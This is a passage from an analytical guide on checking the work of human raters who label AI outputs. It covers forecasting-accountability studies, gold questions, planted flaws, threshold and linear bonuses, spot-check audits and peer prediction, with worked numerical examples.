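The measures had better evidence behind them than most workplace checklists do. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also found that the time people spent deliberating and how often they updated their forecasts predicted accuracy. But a behavior can predict accuracy without causing it. In the earlier years, people presumably opened news stories because they wanted to read them. Their curiosity may have made them accurate, and giving people points for opening news stories won't necessarily make them curious.

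### Which group was more accurate

The main results compare crowds on 135 questions. For each question on each day, the researchers averaged the probabilities of everyone in a group and calculated the Brier score of that average. The last column of the table below converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer to every two-option question to earn the same score.

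| Accountability | Brier score of the crowd | Equivalent constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |

The process crowd was significantly less accurate than the outcome crowd, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the hybrid crowd, by 0.15. Both differences are small by the usual conventions.

The difference was even smaller among individuals. Process-accountable people had Brier scores about 0.018 higher than outcome-accountable people, or roughly 5% of a typical score, and this difference was barely statistically significant. When the researchers measured errors without squaring them, which gives less weight to very bad forecasts, they found no significant difference. Hybrid-accountable people did about as well as outcome-accountable people on both measures.

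The crowds may have differed more than their members because process accountability made people's forecasts more alike. Averaging helps most when people's errors differ. If one forecaster says 60%, another says 90% and the event occurs, their scores are 0.32 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.17. Their average forecast of 75% gets a better score, 0.125. The gain shrinks as forecasts become more alike and disappears when they are identical. The published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule out this explanation, because the crowd and individual analyses weight the forecasts differently. If it is right, process accountability could make combining answers less useful in a project that has several raters judge the same output.

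### How the gap changed over the season

The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, when following good advice would save people from common mistakes. They expected outcome accountability to overtake it once people had had time to experiment and see what worked. The results supported the second prediction more than the first.

Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The estimated gap in Brier scores grew from 0.001 at the start of the season to about 0.04 at the end. Only one of the four analyses, which measured the crowd's accuracy with unsquared errors, showed the process group as more accurate at the start.

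The tables in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* show that the lead over the hybrid group mostly did not grow.

| Measure of accuracy | Did outcome's lead over process grow during the season? | Did outcome's lead over hybrid grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, Brier score | Yes, slightly | No |
| Crowd, unsquared error | Yes | Yes |
| Individuals, Brier score | Yes | No |
| Individuals, unsquared error | Yes | No |

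The outcome crowd also extended its lead over both other crowds while each question was open. It seems to have made better use of incoming news, even though frequent updating also earned process points.

These crowd results are probably less certain than their very small p-values suggest. The analysis appears to count each day's average as a separate observation. But a crowd's forecast usually changes little from one day to the next, so a hundred daily averages contain much less information than a hundred separate questions would.

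Learning is the most natural explanation for the growing gap, but the later questions may also have suited the outcome group better. Retention was also higher under outcome accountability (about 85%) than under hybrid (81%) or process accountability (80%). If the people who left differed from those who stayed, their departure could have changed the comparison in either direction.

### The group that answered to nobody

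The largest and least reliable difference in the study was between a control group with no accountability or feedback, which had a crowd score of 0.41, and an outcome-accountable comparison group, which scored 0.28. The researchers infer that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign people to the control group at random. Its members had mostly heard about the tournament through the press. They faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform and received no training. Any of these differences could have made them less accurate, regardless of accountability.

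The article is somewhat inconsistent here. An earlier passage says that newcomers on the separate platform were randomly assigned either to the control group or to a group that received about 15 minutes of training and was accountable for its accuracy. If the 0.28 comes from the trained group, the comparison is fairer than the researchers' warning implies. Even then, the two groups differed in training and feedback as well as accountability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

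The researchers tried to rule out training as the reason for the control group's poor score by comparing two outcome-accountable crowds. The trained crowd scored 0.277 and the untrained one 0.269, which is not a significant difference. Training is therefore a less likely explanation, but the way control group members joined or their lack of feedback could still explain the score. A project manager shouldn't expect that holding raters accountable will by itself improve scores from 0.41 to 0.28.

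### More persuasive, but no more helpful per reader persuaded

Process accountability did have one clear advantage, which was that its justifications more often led readers to change their own forecasts. The people who graded the justifications were forecasting the same events, and after reading one they could change their forecast and credit the justification. They did so in 10.6% of views when the writer was process-accountable, 9.9% when hybrid-accountable and 8.2% when outcome-accountable. The process and hybrid rates were both significantly higher than the outcome rate.

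Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time. Process-accountable writers led more readers to change their forecasts, but the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to.

Readers as a whole still gained more from process-accountable justifications. If the 85% applies to every group, 1,000 views of these justifications would produce about 90 changes for the better and 16 for the worse, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome-accountable ones. This benefit is useful to an organisation whose members learn from one another's explanations, but much less so to a project that collects only the labels.

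Readers' grades suggest that the process group became more persuasive largely by writing longer comments and applying more of the guidelines. Readers gave 105,216 grades to 9,812 comments, and process-accountable writers scored 0.17 points higher than outcome-accountable writers on the five-point scale. The difference fell to 0.01 points after the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of guidelines that writers said they had used.

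Better forecasters tended to write comments that readers found more useful, but the correlation was only 0.27, so grades for justifications accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. An auditor who used these grades to find the most accurate forecasters would make many mistakes.

Under hybrid accountability, writers were nearly as persuasive as those in the process group, and individual forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. The researchers tried only equal weights for process and outcome, so they could not tell whether a different balance would have worked better.

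### Was it a fair test of process accountability?

The researchers discuss the limits of their experiment in detail. They tested only one version of each scheme, and process accountability can mean anything from rules for every step of a job to a vague request for good reasons. They chose a version between these extremes, giving forecasters detailed advice and letting them decide when to apply it. A defender of process accountability could argue that the guidelines were wrong, too vague, too burdensome or unsuited to the task.

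*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training in the guidelines improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments. In the fourth year, however, trained crowds did no better than untrained ones. The process group may therefore have been working for points that had little to do with accuracy that season, at least for the crowd as a whole.

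Forecasters in all three groups who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate. Each additional guideline per forecast was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 standard deviations better. But process-accountable forecasters scored about 0.1 standard deviations worse than outcome-accountable forecasters who reported using the guidelines equally often. Even if the guidelines caused all of the improvement, the process group would have needed about two and a half more per forecast to close that gap. The average forecaster used 1.6, so asking people to follow the same advice more diligently was unlikely to be enough.

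The difference in feedback between the two groups is a stronger objection. Outcome-accountable forecasters saw their scores as soon as questions closed. The process group received scores monthly, and for the first three months the researchers sent examples of good justifications instead of grading the forecasters' own. Nobody told the process group which pieces of advice they were applying badly. The researchers think more specific feedback might have improved that group's accuracy, though they also suggest more detailed feedback for the outcome group.

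### Conditions that favoured outcome scoring

Accuracy scores are easy to manipulate. In their chapter on accountability systems, Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. They produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. An analyst whose bonus depended on accuracy could similarly take on more easy predictions, or insist that a failed forecast was right except for the timing.

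The tournament's questions had fixed deadlines and clear criteria, so a forecaster who expected an event in May could not claim credit when it happened in July. People could still choose which questions to answer, but the researchers adjusted for difficulty when they compared individuals. Tetlock and Mellers suggest testing whether a clairvoyant could answer a question without asking what it means. A clairvoyant could answer "Will the World Health Organization report a confirmed case?" but would have to ask what "serious" means in "Will the outbreak become serious?"

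The large number of questions also mattered, because luck has less effect as results accumulate. Over 135 questions, the difference between the outcome and process crowds was 3.6 times its standard error. With 20 questions and the same variation, it would have been about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures are for the averages of hundreds of people, and one person's score is much noisier.

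Forecasters also had ten months to learn from their results, with new questions opening as old ones closed. The researchers are unsure whether outcome accountability would work as well with more varied tasks or fewer chances to learn. They think their results apply best where events are moderately unpredictable, such as political forecasts one or two years ahead.

They expect process accountability to work better where people have to coordinate their work, or where following the standard procedure reliably leads to good results. They add that people often do worse than algorithms in such predictable settings, partly because their attention lapses. The more precisely an organisation can define a good process, the easier it is to automate the job.

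## Scoring raters on gold questions and paying for accuracy

The forecasters in the tournament had to wait for events to settle each question, but a project that uses gold questions can score its raters the same day. The project has to find those questions, disguise them as ordinary items, decide how many to use and how to pay for right answers, and replace questions once raters learn to recognise them.

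### Finding items with a sure answer

A gold question needs an answer that nearly all careful raters would give. If a project stored "A" as the right answer to the lake pair, it would mark 40% of careful raters wrong.

Ambiguous items also make careless raters hard to catch. The table below compares a rater who works carefully on every item with one who guesses on a fifth of them. The last column shows roughly how many questions a project would need to limit the risk of mistaking either rater for the other to 5%.

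| Careful raters who give the stored answer | Score of the careful rater | Score of the rater who guesses on 20% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 530 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| 99% | 99% | 89% | 60 |

In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues look for items with high certainty and a format similar to that of ordinary items. To find certain items among thousands of answer pairs, they take a reward model's prediction, p, of how likely raters are to prefer answer A, and calculate:

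certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

Certainty runs from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for a sure thing. If the model scores A five points above B, p is 99.3% and the certainty is 0.99. If the gap is 0.2 points, p is 55% and the certainty is 0.10. The project ranks its items by certainty and takes as many as it needs from the top.

The researchers tested the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model correctly predicted more than 90% of the recorded preferences among the most certain tenth of items, and two smaller reward models gave similar results. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so that result shows only that two models agreed.

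A 90% match is too low for gold, because wrong stored answers could cost a perfect rater the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model make a shortlist for experts to choose from. A project can also set a much stricter cutoff. The gold questions in the researchers' experiment had a predicted probability above 99.99%.

For fact-checking items, a project can store the majority verdict of several experts, as Jain and colleagues did. They also discarded any sentence that at least one of their three experts thought needed no checking. Suppose each of three experts is right on 90% of two-way items and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time. Keeping only the items on which all three agree raises this to 99.9%, but it discards 27% of the items, and those will tend to be the hard ones.

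### Making gold look like ordinary work

Gold questions show how a rater handles other items only if the rater treats both alike. A rater who can spot the gold questions can work carefully on them and guess on everything else. Many surveys use attention checks such as a question with the added line "Please select the first option". The correct answer to these checks is certain, but their unusual format makes them easy to spot.

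Liu and colleagues compared attention checks with disguised gold questions on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They asked 90 people to judge which answer in each pair was safer. Each person saw seven ordinary pairs and two gold pairs, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment if they got both gold pairs right. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs as attention checks, with a sentence telling them which answer to select for the bonus. The table gives average accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

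| Type of gold question | Got both gold pairs right | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that disguised questions better separate good raters from poor ones. The idea is sensible, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. Even if each set of 45 people had split evenly between passing and failing, the 4.1-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points.

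Some conscientious people may also have failed the attention checks. In one published item, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media. The added sentence told people to select the response that recommended posting hurtful comments, but their job was to choose the safer response, so anyone who followed the original instructions would have failed.

All seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show how well gold questions predict accuracy on difficult items. It also doesn't show that disguised questions made anyone more careful, because the gaps are between people who passed and people who failed.

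### Planting flaws in hard items

Items that nearly everyone agrees on are usually easy. With planted flaws, a project can test raters on harder ones too.

For example, a project could take a long answer that experts have already checked and change one date in the middle. A rater who reads only the opening will miss it. In a program, the project could change "less than" to "less than or equal to" and run a test to confirm that the program now fails. Liu and colleagues mention an early version of this approach by Oleson and colleagues (2011). They generated new gold questions from items people had already labelled, and used manual audits to decide what to alter.

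A planted error has to make the answer wrong. For example, an answer might say that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, which is the British recommendation. Changing 40 to 90 wouldn't make it clearly wrong, because 90 mg is the US recommendation for men, and a rater who looks it up could reasonably call the sentence accurate. A second person should check each planted error against reputable sources before the project uses it.

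The project also needs clean items from the same source. If the test has only ten flawed items, a rater who marks everything "Inaccurate" scores 100%. With ten clean items added, that rater scores 50%, and so does one who marks everything "Accurate". A careful rater who finds six of the ten flaws and wrongly rejects one clean item scores 75%. Because 75% would be a poor score on an easy test, the project should set its pass mark by first giving the questions to raters it trusts.

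For preference items, the project can make a gold question by pairing an answer with a damaged copy. Raters can easily tell that two nearly identical answers are a test, so someone has to reword one of them without otherwise changing its quality.

Planted flaws can also change how raters behave on ordinary items. If 10% of ordinary items contain errors and 10 in every 100 items carry a planted flaw, raters will see 19 errors per 100 items instead of 10, and they may become too suspicious of correct answers. The project must also remove the altered items before it calculates how often the model makes mistakes.

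### How many questions to use, and when to replace them

Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. That fits the earlier calculation, in which about 60 clear questions were enough to detect a rater who guesses on a fifth of items. A rater who guesses on everything is much easier to catch, because the chance of guessing all ten of ten two-choice questions correctly is about 1 in 1,000.

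Even a good set of gold questions works for only a limited time. If a rater completes 25 items an hour and one in ten is gold, a set of 50 lasts 20 hours. After that, the gold questions repeat and the rater can tell which items are tests.

Raters can identify gold questions sooner by comparing the items they receive. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Checco and colleagues on this kind of collusion. Suppose a project draws each rater's 1,000 ordinary items at random from a pool of 100,000 and gives everyone the same 50 gold questions. Two raters will share about 10 ordinary items and all 50 gold questions, so an item on both their lists has about a five in six chance of being gold. If each rater instead gets a random 50 from a set of 500 gold questions, two raters will share only about five of them, and the chance falls to about one in three.

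A project can detect leaked gold questions by comparing raters' scores on them with their scores on new gold questions of similar difficulty. If a rater scores 97% on 100 old questions and 80% on 50 new ones, the gap is almost three times its standard error. A rater who spends two minutes on each gold question and ten seconds on each other item has probably learned to recognise the gold questions, and the project should replace the old ones for everyone.

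### Threshold and linear bonuses

Research studies offer some evidence of how people tie pay to accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI, using a search that ran to November 2023. Of the 88 papers that described any part of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only base pay and 47 mentioned base pay and a bonus. The review also counts five with only a bonus, which would make 93 papers, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong. Commercial rating projects may pay differently than research studies.

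The researchers who offered bonuses rarely explained how they chose the amount, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. One study paid $1 for taking part and a threshold bonus of $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%, so a person who just missed the threshold got no bonus. Another study paid a linear bonus of five cents for every correct label.

Small bonuses may not be worth a rater's effort. One study in the review paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one. With two possible answers, someone who guesses earns an average of 1.5 cents per item, and someone who is right 80% of the time earns 3.6 cents. At $15 an hour, the extra 2.1 cents pays for about five seconds of work.

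A project that pays per item can estimate the bonus it needs. Suppose careful work takes an extra minute, worth 25 cents at $15 an hour, and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. If every item counted towards the bonus, the bonus would have to be at least 63 cents per right answer (25 ÷ 0.4). If only one item in ten is gold and raters can't tell which, it would have to be at least $6.25 per right answer on a gold question. If raters are paid by the hour, their pay already covers the extra minute, so the bonus can be smaller.

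Suppose a project uses 50 gold questions and pays a bonus of up to $50. A threshold bonus would pay $50 for 45 or more right answers, and a linear bonus would pay $1 for each right answer.

| Rater's true accuracy | Average threshold bonus | Average linear bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.04 | $35.00 |
| 80% | $2.40 | $40.00 |
| 85% | $10.97 | $42.50 |
| 90% | $30.81 | $45.00 |
| 95% | $48.11 | $47.50 |
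| 99% | $50.00 | $49.50 |

The threshold strongly rewards improvement near the pass mark. A rater who goes from 85% to 90% gains about $20 on average, compared with $2.50 under linear pay. But a rater at 70% has almost no financial reason to aim for 80%, and one at 99% would lose less than $2 by slipping to 95%.

Linear pay, such as $1 per right answer, encourages every rater to improve, but only slightly. It also gives an average of $25 to someone who guesses on 50 two-way questions. Paying $2 for every right answer beyond the 25th would cut that average to about $3 and double the reward for improvement.

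### How quickly each bonus approaches the ideal

In both of their 2025 papers, Liu and colleagues compare these bonuses with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how carefully a rater works and so can pay a fixed sum for the effort it wants. When pay depends on gold questions, it also depends partly on luck. Raters who dislike risk need extra money to accept this, so the company gets less for what it spends. Liu and colleagues calculated how fast this loss shrinks as the number of gold questions, n, increases.

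With n questions, the loss is on the order of 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus and 1/n under a linear bonus, which shrinks faster. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 reduces the loss to about 42% of its original size under a threshold bonus and 25% under a linear one. These percentages compare each bonus with itself, so we can't tell from them which is better at 25 questions.

The threshold bonus improves more slowly because raters adjust to it:

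1. Extra care does most to improve a rater's chance of the bonus when she is close to the pass mark. On a graph, the value of extra care is a bell-shaped curve around that mark, and the curve gets taller and narrower as n increases.
2. The rater keeps increasing her care until any more would cost her more effort than it is worth. She ends up slightly above the pass mark, at a distance on the order of √(log n / n).
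3. If the company adds questions, luck matters less and she can safely move closer to the mark.
4. Because she has moved closer, her chance of failing falls only on the order of 1/√(n log n). If she had stayed where she was, it would have fallen exponentially.

In an earlier analysis, Frick and colleagues (2023) found that the loss shrinks exponentially under a threshold bonus, but they assumed that people choose from a fixed list of effort levels. Raters can adjust their effort in small steps, such as being careful on 91% of items instead of 92%, so the later model is probably more realistic for this work.

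In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues also show that no payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate. The size of the loss depends on how much each check reveals about a rater's commitment level, θ, which they measure with a quantity called Fisher information:

information = c² / (1 − c²θ²)

Here c measures how strongly the chance of passing a check depends on commitment. For a gold question, c is 2p − 1, where p is now the share of careful raters who would give the stored answer. If θ is 0.9, a question with a p of 99% provides about 105 times as much information as one with a p of 60%. Under linear pay, doubling the information per question reduces the loss as much as doubling the number of questions does, and under a threshold it reduces the loss nearly as much.

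Linear pay is not always the better choice, despite its faster rate. Liu and colleagues note that a threshold gives the company clearer control over quality, because raters settle near it. Kaur and colleagues found a study that combined the two, paying people in proportion to performance once they had reached a minimum. The theory also attributes poor ratings to a lack of care, but a rater may work hard and still not know enough about the subject.

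### What happened when Google DeepMind offered a bonus

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a threshold bonus equal to the hourly rate, which raters earned by completing at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. They measured its effect using 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about.

Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus, and a separate group was right 68.9% of the time with it, which was not a significant difference. Based on the published standard error, the true effect could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8, so a useful improvement is still possible. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group without the bonus, but the text repeatedly gives 67.3%.

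On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). These raters never saw the AI's verdict, but the sentences it got wrong were also harder for people. The bonus may have led raters to keep looking for evidence. However, this was one of many comparisons and only just reached significance. Judging from the overall figures, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the sentences the AI got right.

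The bonus also did not help raters who had AI assistance. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected evidence were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance either, which means accepting an AI assistant's judgment when it is wrong. When the AI was wrong, raters with the bonus who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than those who worked alone.

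The researchers ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the groups without a bonus, so timing could have affected these comparisons. In a later round, after many of the raters had gained practice, unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences rose to 74.1%, a larger increase than the bonus had produced.

The raters may already have been trying hard, since they earned an hourly wage and had been instructed to put quality before quantity. Those who could earn the bonus took longer over each rating but were not clearly more accurate overall. If the raters' errors came more from a lack of skill than a lack of effort, training might have helped more than a bonus.

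Under this rule, the bonus also depended a lot on luck. A rater who completed six ratings had to get five right, because four out of six is only 67%. The table shows the chance of earning the bonus for raters with different true accuracy. The middle row is the most typical, because raters in the main assistance experiments averaged about 14 ratings an hour.

| Ratings completed | Right answers needed | Chance at 67.3% accuracy | Chance at 80% | Chance at 90% |
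|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 36% | 66% | 89% |
| 14 | 12 | 11% | 45% | 84% |
| 28 | 23 | 7% | 50% | 94% |

With six ratings, a rater who is right 67.3% of the time is more than half as likely to earn the bonus as one who is right 80% of the time. With 28 ratings, she is about an eighth as likely. More ratings therefore make the rule better at distinguishing the two raters, but the 80% rater still misses the bonus half the time. A project that wants to pay the bonus to most raters who are right 80% of the time has to set a lower pass mark. Weaker raters can also improve their chances by completing fewer items.

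Raters could also avoid difficult sentences by saying they did not need checking, because those ratings didn't count towards the bonus. A project can watch for this by comparing how often raters use such options before and after it introduces a bonus.

Scoring uncertainty as an error creates the opposite problem. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong when they calculated accuracy. If a bonus were based on accuracy scored that way, an unsure rater would do better to guess. Liu and colleagues mention a payment method by Shah and Zhou (2016) that encourages people to skip questions they aren't confident about.

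### When the gold is easier than the real work

Raters can do well on gold questions but poorly on the items that matter. In the later round of the DeepMind study, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, which implies about 84% of those outside the difficult 280. A project that took its gold questions from those easier sentences would overestimate the raters' accuracy on the difficult ones by about 10 points.

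This could easily happen in projects where an AI rates the easy items and sends people only the ones it is unsure about. If the same AI picks gold questions by how certain it is of the answer, none of them will resemble the raters' real work. Raters may also recognise them easily, because every other item is hard.

Gold questions may be too easy if almost everyone passes them, or if raters score much higher on them than in spot checks of their ordinary work. The project can then plant flaws in items as difficult as those the raters normally see.

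### When raters give the answer they think the project expects

A bonus for matching the stored answers to gold questions, like a bonus for agreeing with an auditor, can pay raters to give an answer they think is wrong. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that a sentence is inaccurate. She also thinks most people would miss the problem, so she estimates an 80% chance that the stored answer is "Accurate" if the item is gold. Answering "Accurate" gives her the best chance of a bonus. Her answer doesn't affect her pay if the item is ordinary, so she has this incentive even when only one item in 100 is gold.

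If raters respond this way, they may use labels such as "Disputed" less often after the bonus begins. They may also agree with one another more without getting better at finding planted flaws. Flaws planted in otherwise convincing answers are especially useful here, because the rating that looks expected is wrong.

A project can also let raters challenge a stored answer and pay them if an expert agrees with them. The expert's time costs money, but once the project corrects the answer, it stops penalising raters who get that question right.

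## Checking finished ratings by spot checks and later verification

Gold questions and planted flaws test raters on prepared items, whereas spot checks, or audits, review work that raters have already handed in. Raters can't tell which items will be audited, because the project picks them afterwards. But every audit takes an expert's time, so the project has to work out how few audits it needs.

### When audits make careful work pay

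A rater who cares only about money will work carefully on an item if this condition holds:

audit rate × increase in the chance of passing × stake ≥ cost of care

The stake is the difference between what a rater gets for passing an audit and what she gets for failing one. It could be a bonus, a deduction or the loss of future work.

Suppose careful work takes an extra 2.4 minutes, worth $0.60 at $15 an hour, and raises the chance of passing an audit from 60% to 90%. If an expert audits 5% of items, the stake must be at least $40 to cover the extra time (0.60 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.3). At an audit rate of 20%, $10 is enough.

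A project could try to save money by auditing very few items and offering very large bonuses. In this example, a careful rater's bonus would average $1.80 per item at every audit rate, but her actual earnings would depend much more on luck when audits are rare. The table shows what she would earn from 500 items if she received a bonus for each audit she passed.

| Audit rate | Smallest bonus per pass | Audits | Average total | Standard deviation |
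|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | 5 | $900 | $134 |
| 5% | $40 | 25 | $900 | $60 |
| 20% | $10 | 100 | $900 | $30 |

A careless rater would average $600. But with only five audits, about a third of careless raters pass at least four, and 41% of careful raters fail at least one.

Careful rating raises the chance of passing a check by an amount that depends on what a lazy rater would do instead. If most items are fine, she will approve everything rather than guess at random. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, analyse this problem for students who grade one another's assignments while a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward for matching the assistant is worth 25 times the effort of grading carefully.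 A student who always answers "good" matches the assistant 74% of the time, and a careful student matches 82% of the time. Because care adds only eight percentage points, the assistant has to check half of the assignments to make it worthwhile (1/25 ÷ 0.08).

The assistant can check fewer assignments if she checks the rarer grade more often. Under the researchers' formula, she should check about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones. With three students per assignment, she then checks 18% of the assignments instead of 50%. Students earn the reward only on grades that she checks, so a student who calls everything good gets few chances to earn it.

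A rating project could copy this by auditing "Inaccurate" verdicts more often than "Accurate" ones, provided that raters can earn money from an audit. If they can only lose money, the same policy would discourage them from reporting errors. The result comes from a mathematical model that assumes the designers know how common good assignments are and how often graders make mistakes.

### How many audits identify a careless rater

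Audits can make care worthwhile on average and still be far too few to tell who is careful. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on how humans help LLMs, calculate how often a rater and an expert will agree on preference items:

agreement = (1 + cθ) / 2

Here θ is the rater's commitment level, and c measures how clear-cut the items are. For a single item, c is 4 × (p − ½) × (e − ½), where p is the share of careful raters who would choose answer A and e is the chance that the expert would. The project uses the average of c over all items. If p and e are both 80%, c is 0.36, and if they are both about 97%, c is 0.9.

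When c is 0.36, a fully committed rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of items agrees 64.4% of the time. A project would need about 1,900 audits to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. When c is 0.9, the two rates are 95% and 86%, and about 110 audits are enough. Raters who guess on a larger share of items can be detected with fewer audits.

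| Careless rater's commitment level | Audits needed, c = 0.36 | Audits needed, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 110 |
| 50% | 310 | 25 |
| 0% | 80 | 10 |

If a rater completes 1,000 items a week and an expert audits 5% of them, collecting 110 audits will take just over two weeks and collecting 1,900 will take almost nine months.

The difficulty arises partly because another careful expert might have given a different verdict. Comparing raters with the majority verdict of a large panel would raise c from 0.36 to 0.6 on the same items and reduce the number of audits from 1,900 to about 530, but the project would have to pay the whole panel for each audit.

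Liu and colleagues estimated the minimum number of audits needed for four real preference datasets. In three of them, PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, most pairs of answers were close calls, and it took 100 to 500 audits to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. Skywork, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. These are best-case figures because they assume the auditor knows exactly what share of careful raters would choose each answer. The researchers add that a company able to pay experts for several hundred audits per rater each week could hire those experts to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check them.

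The project also has to know c, because it can't tell negligence from a difference in taste by the agreement rate alone. An agreement rate of 64.4% could come from a rater who guesses on a fifth of items when c is 0.36. It could equally come from a fully committed rater whose tastes differ slightly from the expert's, so that c is 0.29 for her.

### Giving a rater the same item twice

The self-consistency check removes the expert's taste from the comparison. Liu and colleagues calculate how often a rater's two answers will match:

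agreement = (1 + (1 − δ)θ) / 2

The new term, δ, accounts for careful raters who change their minds. It is the share of carefully judged items on which the second answer is no better than a coin flip. If δ is 10%, a fully committed rater contradicts herself on 5% of repeats. The arithmetic is then the same as for expert audits with a c of 0.9, so about 110 repeats could replace 1,900 expert audits on items with a c of 0.36. Each repeat costs only as much as one more rating.

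By these formulas, a repeat is more informative than an expert audit whenever 1 − δ is larger than c, which is likely when most pairs are close calls. The advantage is less certain in practice, because Liu and colleagues tried several values of δ in their comparison and the true value will vary between projects. A rater who remembers her first answer can also repeat it without rereading the item, so the project should leave a long gap before the repeat. On preference items, it can also swap the order of the answers, so that a rater who always clicks the one on the left will contradict herself every time.

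The check misses raters who are consistently fooled. Someone who always prefers the longer answer, or believes every confident sentence, will give the same rating twice and score 100%, while the careful rater in the example scores 95%. A bonus for consistency would therefore pay the most to raters who follow simple rules unrelated to quality. The check is more useful for choosing which raters to audit than for setting their pay.

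### Comparing raters with one another

A project can also pay raters by comparing their answers with those of others who judged the same items, which economists call peer prediction. In its simplest form, a rater earns a bonus whenever her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so peer prediction seems a cheap way to motivate raters on items that no expert audits.

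Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that paying people for matching one another's reports can make things worse, because they can match without doing the work. Students who grade essays, for example, could all go by length or the number of grammatical mistakes, which they can see at a glance. A payment rule based only on the students' reports can't distinguish careful judgments from any other signal they share. The researchers prove that no general rule of this kind can guarantee that honest, careful work pays everyone the most.

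They then compare paying raters a flat amount for items the expert doesn't check, whatever they answer, with paying them a peer bonus. For every general peer prediction rule they knew of, the peer bonus required at least as many spot checks as the flat payment.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose careful work costs a rater $0.60 and makes her right 90% of the time, while judging by length makes her right 60% of the time. Each audit puts $10 at stake. With flat pay, the expert has to audit 20% of items, as before.

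Suppose the project adds $1 for matching another rater on each unaudited item. If everyone else judges by length, a rater who does the same always matches them, while a careful rater matches them only 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Being careful then costs her an average of 42 cents in peer bonuses on each unaudited item, on top of the 60 cents of effort. The expert has to audit about 30% of items before a rater would gain by switching from judging by length to judging carefully.

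The same peer bonus helps if everyone else is already careful, because it reinforces whatever habit the group already has. In a careful group, a careful rater matches her colleagues 82% of the time and a rater who judges by length matches them 58% of the time, so auditing 13% of items is enough to keep a rater careful.

Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. They also report that spot checks without peer comparison worked well over three years in a large university course.

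In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute Gao and colleagues' conclusion. They point out that Gao and colleagues hold the stake fixed, although a project could raise it and check fewer items. Gao and colleagues also add up payments item by item, whereas a tournament that ranks raters can often motivate the same effort for less money. Finally, Gao and colleagues assume that all lazy raters see the same cue and therefore give identical answers.

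Xu and colleagues rate each peer prediction rule by its spot check equivalence, the share of items a project would have to check against the truth to motivate raters equally well. They simulated 50 raters and 500 items, with five raters per item. When everyone's effort was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, two simple rules that paid raters for matching one another's ratings did better than spot-checking 60% of the items. The rules did much worse when effort was low, because a score based on other raters' guesses is mostly noise.

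However, the lazier raters in this simulation guessed at random, so they had no common cue to follow. Xu and colleagues accept that shared cues could still be a very strong criticism of peer prediction in practice. For example, it is much easier to judge whether an LLM's answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Other researchers have tried to solve the problem by paying careful raters to give their own answer and also predict the answer a low-effort rater would give.

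The assumption that raters share a cue is extreme, but it fits people who rate AI outputs better than the assumption that they guess at random, because they can all see an answer's length, tone and formatting without effort. A project that can afford some spot checks should therefore prefer flat pay for the items it doesn't check, unless it has good evidence that most of its raters are already careful.

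### When the auditor is fooled too

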